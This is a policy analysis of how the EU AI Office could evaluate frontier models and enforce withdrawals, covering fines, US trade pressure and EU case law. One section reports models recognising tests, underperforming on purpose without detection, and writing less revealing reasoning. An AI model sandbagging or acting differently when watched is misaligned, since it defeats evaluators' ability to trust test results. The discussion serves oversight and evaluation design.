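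The Office plans to hold an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's, including to internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises the possibility of access to training data, monitoring systems and incident records.

Embedded evaluators could fill several gaps in the Office's knowledge. They might see failed tests that a company left out of its report, or notice an incident it had overlooked. They could also examine a model long before release, while the company can still change its plans. But people who spend months inside a company may come to share its assumptions or want another contract from it. The Office is therefore asking about cooling-off periods, rotation, who should grade evaluators, and when a company may delay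 or redact their findings. It has not yet settled any of these questions, and the workshop creates no new right of access.

Finland and Estonia have called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and Hungary has called for a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. A cleared team would be especially useful for testing weapons risks, because the tests may produce dangerous information.

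If the Office wanted to test a model's weights on its own computers, it would also need somewhere secure to keep them, since a leak from the Office would be as bad as one from the provider. The implementing regulation, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also covers access through the provider's own systems. That is safer and quicker, but the Office then has to trust that the provider is showing it the same model that customers use.

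### What tests can miss

To contradict a provider, the AI Office needs to find only one serious problem that the provider missed. This is easier than proving that a model is safe, which even a well-staffed Office would have trouble doing.

The hypothetical provider's restricted model is acceptable only if its safeguards stop at least two-thirds of cases, and the provider claims that they stop 80%. If the Office's evaluators make 30 separate attempts and the safeguards stop 24, that is also 80%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 63% and 90%, so it might be below two-thirds. If the safeguards stop 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%, which is entirely above two-thirds and so supports the provider. Making 100 attempts is feasible, but finding evaluators as skilled as the attackers the provider should fear is much harder. The Office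 would learn little from less skilled evaluators, however many attempts they made.

Evaluators can also underestimate what a model can do if they fail to draw out its abilities (weak elicitation). Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 10% of single attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts and can tell when one has worked, it solves the task about 65% of the time. With a risk tier set at 50%, the same model would count as safe on the first result and dangerous on the second. Better tools or further training can have a similar effect. The provider's staff know their model best, so an outside team that finds nothing may have tested it less well, which makes a reassuring result from outsiders much less convincing than a dangerous one.

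Rare behaviour is difficult to find because it can take so many runs to appear. Anthropic's three breaches in more than 140,000 runs amount to about one in 47,000, if each breach took place in a single run. At that rate, an evaluator who made 1,000 similar runs would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing a breach, and would have needed about 140,000 runs for a 95% chance. The breaches also depended on a faulty test environment, so an evaluator with a correctly configured one might never have seen them. For behaviour like this, the company's own records are a better source than new tests, so access to logs may be more useful to the Office than access to the model.

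A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, but in others, when instructed to do badly on purpose, it could do so without being detected. Neither OpenAI nor the Office can therefore rely on a perfect score alone, although these results do not show that the model hid anything in the first test.

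One way to check is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it is probably in a test, that is a warning to the evaluators. But Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did, so this evidence is getting weaker just as evaluators need it more. The Commission's November question about models that are harder to monitor therefore applies to a provider's evidence as well as its safeguards after release.

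It helps to use realistic tests, such as ones built from records of real use, and to compare a model's behaviour across tests that it should find equally easy. Both methods take time and expertise, and Virkkunen has said that evaluating advanced models is becoming harder and needs more of each. The Office could also ask the provider to show that its tests would have caught a model that was hiding something. The provider could do this by training a model to hide a known ability and checking whether its testers find it. If they did not, the provider would struggle to defend a claim that its real model had hidden nothing.

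### The call to verify providers' claims

In November 2026 three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with the Act's stronger powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

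Their criticism is largely correct, because a provider reports its own training computation, writes its own acceptance criteria and selects most of the evidence it sends to the Office.

The letter gives two examples of claims to verify, computing power and evaluation results. Computing power is easier to verify because a large training run leaves traces in cloud contracts, chip purchases and electricity use, which the Office could compare with the figure the provider reports. A rough check would usually show whether a model is well above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but not whether it is just below.

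The Office could verify evaluation results by repeating a random sample of a provider's tests. This would discourage false reporting at modest cost. It would not reveal that the provider had chosen easy tests, because the Office would get the same reassuring results. To find that kind of error, the Office needs people who can design harder tests, and it lacks them far more than it lacks legal powers.

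Neither the Commission nor the large AI companies appear to have answered the letter publicly by early December. The Commission's call for the January workshop, published on 27 November, partly meets the letter's requests, but it refers to evaluators' proposals and not to the letter. CCIA Europe had already argued, in the debate over the implementing regulation, that the Office should get access to a model only as a last resort. If the Office followed that advice, it would test a model only when the provider's documents had already raised doubts, and it would miss providers whose documents were convincing but wrong.

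## Would the Commission take a leading model off the market, and would the order hold?

The Commission would probably take a leading model off the market only after its own tests had shown the model to be dangerous and better safeguards had failed. In that case the EU courts would probably uphold the decision. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the Commission has more reasons to hold back, and a withdrawal would be much harder to defend.

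### What a provider loses by refusing

If a provider ignores a withdrawal request, the Commission's main sanction is a fine, and the maximum is small for a leading AI company. It is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or about 11 days' revenue (0.03 × 365). A company whose revenue has since doubled takes in that much in about five and a half days.

Anthropic is an extreme example. Its run rate, which projects recent revenue over a whole year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and a fine of 3% of that would be $270 million. By the end of July 2026 the run rate had passed $65 billion, according to a Reuters report that cited an unnamed source. That is about $178 million a day, so the fine would equal about a day and a half of revenue.

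A fast-growing company's turnover for the year is lower than its December run rate, so Anthropic's maximum fine in 2026 is probably below $0.27 billion. A fine in 2027 could be much larger, because the calculation would use 2026 turnover.

These comparisons make the fine look weaker than it is, because a provider that obeys gives up sales only in the EU. For example, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, faces a maximum fine of €600 million, which equals 55 days of its EU sales. If it withdrew one model and half of the customers' spending moved to its other models, the lost sales would take 110 days to match the fine.

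But the actual fine is likely to be below the maximum. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 50% chance of a fine, and expects it to be half the maximum. The expected cost of refusing is then €150 million, which equals the sales lost in 27 days off the market. Lost sales overstate lost profit, because a model that is switched off costs nothing to run. At a profit margin of 50%, lost profit would take 55 days to reach €150 million. A provider that cared only about money would therefore obey a request to fix the model within a month, but might well defy one that would keep it off the market for half a year.

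Losing the whole EU market would cost this provider €4 billion a year, nearly seven times the maximum fine. But the Commission has no power to expel a provider's entire range of models over one dangerous model. A provider that defied the Commission could still lose European business, since a bank or a ministry would probably stop using a model that the Commission had publicly asked the provider to withdraw.

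### Dependence on American models

Europe has few advanced models of its own to fall back on. The investor Judith Dada writes in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with more than 75% in the United States. In its 7 July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission warned that Europe would stay vulnerable as long as it relied on advanced foreign AI that others could "suddenly switch off". Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, cite this plan as evidence that regulating a technology is not the same as controlling it.

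A withdrawal could also weaken Europe's cyber defences, because the most capable models help find security flaws before criminals do. A hospital in Lyon that used a model this way would lose it, while a criminal group outside the EU could keep using the same model to attack the hospital.

For the same reason, withdrawing a model from the EU market may remove only part of the danger. In the earlier example, a published trick raised the remaining risk from the provider's restricted model to 0.15% a year, above its limit of 0.1%. If a fifth of that risk comes from users in the EU, withdrawing the model there reduces the total only to 0.12%. To meet its limit, the provider would also have to restrict the model outside the EU, which the Commission cannot require.

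However, Europe depends on American models as a group more than on any single one. If the Commission removed one model, most customers could switch to a competitor's or to an older version. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises software developers to build their products so that changing models only requires a configuration change. A withdrawal would harm companies that had done this far less than those whose products worked with only one model. The dependence argument is much stronger if all the leading models have the same flaw, or if no other model can do important defensive work that the withdrawn one did.

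### Trade pressure from Washington

The Commission also has to consider how the US government would respond. On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. The next day President Trump announced a trade investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU, as Superville and Binkley (2026) report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. The legal basis would be Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs over trade practices found to be unreasonable or discriminatory. The US trade representative had already said that the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

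Ordering a model off the market would probably provoke Washington more than a fine does. Google could pay its fine and keep trading, but an AI company would lose access to a market of about 450 million people for what might be its main product. The EU also has security interests at stake. It accepted the 2025 trade deal partly because Trump had threatened to reduce American security commitments, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*.

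Still, the threats have not stopped enforcement. In September 2025 Trump threatened tariffs over an earlier Google fine, and ten months later the Commission fined the company again. But the new fine was among the smallest it had imposed on Google, so the pressure may have affected the amount. Politico, in an analysis carried by iPress (2026), described the EU as less vulnerable than a year earlier, partly because the US Supreme Court had struck down Trump's largest tariffs. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, told Politico that the strategy was to buy time through dialogue.

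Trump had still not formally opened the threatened investigation by 28 November, when Townhall's opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) urged him to do so. By then the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and Brussels hoped that a weaker president would be easier to deal with, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Townhall concludes instead that a president without a majority in Congress has more reason to use the powers that don't need one, including trade measures.

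The pressure also extends to taxes. In late November the US State Department repeated its opposition to an EU tax on digital services, and technology trade associations warned of aggressive retaliation, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. The Commission might therefore delay action on a model because of a dispute unrelated to AI safety.

### Can a provider threaten to leave?

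A provider that withdraws its dangerous model from the EU has done what the Commission asked. Threatening to leave puts pressure on the Commission only if the provider would also withdraw its safer models, which European customers rely on. That would cost the hypothetical provider €4 billion a year, and competitors would take its customers. When the enforcement powers began in August, OpenAI and Google promised to keep working with the Commission and to comply with the new rules, according to *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026).

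Providers would more plausibly release new models later in Europe, or with fewer features. Google did something similar under the Digital Markets Act. *Europe fines Google $1 billion for ‘harming’ rivals* (Ziady, 2026) reports Google's statement that complying meant removing search features that Europeans love, such as live hotel prices. A provider that delays its European launches breaks no rule in Chapter V, and the Commission gets the blame for the missing products.

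### Why withdrawal may be easier than it looks

A provider can switch off a hosted model within hours and switch it back on later, although it cannot retrieve open weights. Withdrawing a model by mistake therefore does limited and mostly repairable damage, while failing to withdraw a dangerous one may allow an irreversible catastrophe. This is a reason to act early, but not to withdraw every doubtful model, because European customers would soon stop building on services that might disappear at any time.

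The Commission may only need to restrict the model, not withdraw it entirely. It could ask the provider to limit the model to vetted users, disable the functions that let it act on its own, or remove one version from sale. Cornelißen points out that a restriction might just mean that the EU lacks certain versions or functions. Such a measure would disrupt European customers less, give the US government less reason to complain and be easier to defend in court. It is also close to what Anthropic and OpenAI have done voluntarily with their cyber models, so a provider could hardly claim that it was impossible.

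### The Commission's public threats

Asked by a reporter on 11 September 2026 about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned recall in connection with particular incidents.

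The words "in extreme cases" suggest that the Commission sees withdrawal as a last resort. A few days later, Regnier said that companies had to prove that citizens could use their services safely, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. Signatories accepted that burden of proof in the Code, but the Commission would have to justify a withdrawal request itself. Regnier also said that the EU wanted the newest models in Europe, which makes the Commission less likely to remove one on weak evidence.

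Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, backed a slowdown in frontier AI in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) noted that this put her at odds with Trump, who had dismissed the alarm about AI safety. Her practical proposals were modest. She offered to invite the leading laboratories to a discussion and promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) summed up her steps against AI-enabled hacking as partnerships and a meeting.

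According to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), von der Leyen argued in the same speech that Europe could gain the greatest value from AI without developing frontier models itself. That strategy depends on access to other countries' models. The Commission could still withdraw a dangerous one, but doing so often would damage its own industrial policy.

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament gave her plan a mixed response. Sceptics doubted that Europe could slow the technology at all, since most of the leading developers are outside Europe. The objection is sound for development, because the Commission cannot stop a training run in California. It is weaker for supply, because an American company needs to comply with EU law to sell to European customers.

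The three non-profits that wrote to the European Council in November worried, conversely, that the Commission would not use its powers. Its actions so far give that worry some support. In October Virkkunen said the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps", according to Bot Mutiny. In November she told reporters in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information, but that investigations were possible, ECO reported. By early December the Commission had not announced any finding that a provider of a model with systemic risk had broken the Act, or any request to restrict or withdraw a model.

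### How quickly providers have obeyed other orders

A provider can cut off a hosted model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it would abruptly disable the models, according to Mediafax's *SUA limitează accesul străinilor la AI avansată*. Dada calls this the first time a government had forced the withdrawal of a frontier model already released to the public.

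The US order settles the technical question, but it is weaker evidence that a provider would obey Brussels. The US government was using export controls against a company on its own territory, while the Commission would be making a request backed by a fine. The Commission objected to the US order on the ground that such measures should not discriminate against partners, but it acknowledged that the models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, so it could withdraw them later without contradicting itself. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, so at least one European body had access again.

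On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an immediate temporary ban on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and age checks. OpenAI complied at once, but Italy was a small part of its market. The changes also needed little work, whereas making a model stop helping attackers could take much longer.

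The same authority had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It asked how the company handled personal data, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found the answer completely insufficient and ordered a block two days after its first request. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could still use it. An order works much better against a company with European customers, contracts and assets to lose.

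The Commission's best precedent is TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that gave users rewards for watching videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in April 2024. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required the company to assess the risks of such a feature before launch. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the assessment. On 22 April it opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. It then committed to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding on 5 August.

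TikTok gave up the rewards within a week, before the Commission had proved that they were addictive. The missing risk assessment was enough to start the case, and a missing or plainly inadequate one could be enough for an AI model too. But the rewards were only a minor feature in two countries, and the Digital Services Act expressly lets the Commission order interim measures. For AI models, the Commission's power to issue an interim order rests on a disputed implementing regulation. A provider with its main product at stake would have good reason to challenge that power in court.

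Cases under the Digital Markets Act have been much slower. The Commission opened its investigation of Google in March 2024 and imposed the €890 million fine 28 months later. Engadget's *Europe hits Google with $1 billion fine for boxing-out rivals* puts the fine at less than 1% of the company's quarterly profit of $112.1 billion, though that figure is almost certainly revenue. The decision gave Google 60 days to change its conduct. In September, within the deadline, Google changed how it displays search results, according to the German trade site etailment.

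A fine of this size probably did not persuade Google by itself. Google also faced daily penalties if it continued, and the Commission probably has no equivalent for a provider that keeps an AI model on sale. A provider could pay a single fine and stay on the market, so the Google case is weaker evidence of compliance than it first appears.

### Going to court

A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, normally within two months and ten days of learning of it. The Court can hear such an action only against an act with binding legal effects. The Commission could argue that a "request" under Article 93 has no such effects, but this argument would be weak because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The provider could also wait and challenge the fine, which the Court may cancel, reduce or increase. The losing side can appeal to the Court of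 Justice on points of law.

Challenging the decision in court does not suspend it. To keep its model on sale in the meantime, the provider has to ask the General Court's president for interim relief. It must show that its case is plausible at first sight and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The president also weighs the interests on both sides. Lost revenue usually does not count as irreparable, since money can compensate for it later, unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position.

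An AI provider could make a fair argument on the last point, because customers who rebuild their products around a competitor's model may not return. In September 2023, Amazon won interim relief from a duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of its advertisements. It lost that relief six months later, when the vice-president of the Court of Justice gave priority to the law's aims. The balance of interests would probably be harder for an AI provider to win than it was for Amazon, because the order would be meant to prevent a possible catastrophe.

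The interim decision may matter more than the final one. According to Engadget, Google lost its last appeal against a 2017 fine in 2024 and against a 2018 fine in July 2026. Even a case a quarter as long would probably outlast the commercial life of an AI model. If the president refuses to suspend a withdrawal, the provider loses the model's best months even if it eventually wins, while a suspension exposes the public to the risk for the same period.

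In the final judgment, the Court would check whether the withdrawal was proportionate. The measure must be suitable for its aim, there must be no milder measure that would work as well, and the burden must not be excessive. If most of the risk to Europe comes from users elsewhere, the provider could argue that withdrawal is unsuitable. That would probably fail, since a measure can be suitable if it makes a real contribution to reducing the risk. The provider would have a much better chance arguing that vetting the users would have been enough, so the Commission should record which milder measures it considered and why they would not work.

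Judges largely defer to the Commission on complex technical questions and look mainly for manifest errors. But they check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. An evaluation by unskilled testers, or one that ignored the provider's newest safeguards, could fail this check.

### Precaution, and a risk that nobody has measured

The leading case on acting under uncertainty is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, decided in September 2002. Farmers were feeding animals an antibiotic called virginiamycin to make them grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, making some human medicines useless. Scientists had not proved this would happen, and the EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was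 no immediate risk to public health, but the Council banned the product anyway.

Pfizer lost the case. The Court held that public authorities need not wait until science has fully established a risk and its severity, but that they cannot base a precautionary measure on a purely hypothetical risk or "mere conjecture". They must assess the evidence as thoroughly as circumstances allow, and the available data must adequately support their concern. They may depart from their experts' advice if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Pfizer had also asked for the ban to be suspended during the case, but the Court's president refused in 1999, giving more weight to public health than to the company's losses.

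A later case, *Artegodan* (T-74/00), concerned the withdrawal of slimming drugs. The Court placed the burden of proof on the authority but did not require it to resolve the scientific uncertainty. Solid evidence that reasonably raised doubts about the drugs could be enough. The Commission still lost because it had no new scientific data to justify the withdrawal and lacked the power to order it. The Court's standard of evidence resembles the "serious and substantiated concern" in Article 93, though the AI Act's wording sounds somewhat stricter.

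The Commission must also consider what harm its measure could do. In May 2018 the General Court upheld the Commission's restrictions on three neonicotinoid pesticides that threatened bees, but largely annulled similar restrictions on another pesticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. Before withdrawing a leading model, the Commission should therefore examine how many hospitals, companies and security teams rely on it and what they could use instead.

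A model's risk can be unknown in different ways, which lead to different results in court. In the earlier example, an evaluation leaves the remaining risk somewhere between 0.075% and 0.12% a year, so it could be above or below the provider's limit. The evaluators know that the safeguards fail often and how an attacker could get past them, so the risk is not hypothetical. Under *Pfizer*, this evidence could support new safeguards or a restriction to fewer users. Withdrawal would be harder to justify unless the Commission could show that those measures would not be enough.

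Now suppose there has been no evaluation, and the Commission knows only that the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that its Model Report is poor. These facts show that the provider did its assessment badly, but not that the model can help anyone do serious harm. Ordering a withdrawal on this basis would come close to the conjecture that the Court ruled out. The Commission would have a better case if it fined the provider for the inadequate assessment and tested the model itself.

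Most real cases would probably fall between the two. There might be no reliable figure for how well the safeguards work, but tests might show that the model can find unknown security flaws, or a very similar model might have caused an incident elsewhere. The Commission could then ask for a temporary restriction while it evaluates the model. If the restriction halved the hypothetical provider's EU sales for six weeks, it would cost about €230 million. A court would want real evidence before upholding the restriction, but probably less than for a permanent withdrawal.

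Under *Pfizer*, the public authorities also decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society. Neither the Act nor the Code sets such a level, so the provider could accuse the Commission of inventing one for a single company. The Commission's best answer is to use the provider's own limit. A company that wrote 0.1% into its Framework, and told the AI Office that this limit kept the risk acceptable, would have trouble persuading a judge that 0.15% is acceptable. This gives providers a reason to write vague criteria, but criteria too vague to use against a provider in court may also fail to meet the Code's requirement that risk tiers be measurable.

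A provider could also run few tests, keep poor records and then argue that nobody had shown any danger. The Court did not deal with that situation in *Pfizer*, but it required only an assessment as thorough as circumstances allowed. If the provider had refused access to the model, the Commission could reasonably ask the judges to accept weaker evidence than they would expect from an authority that had been free to test it.
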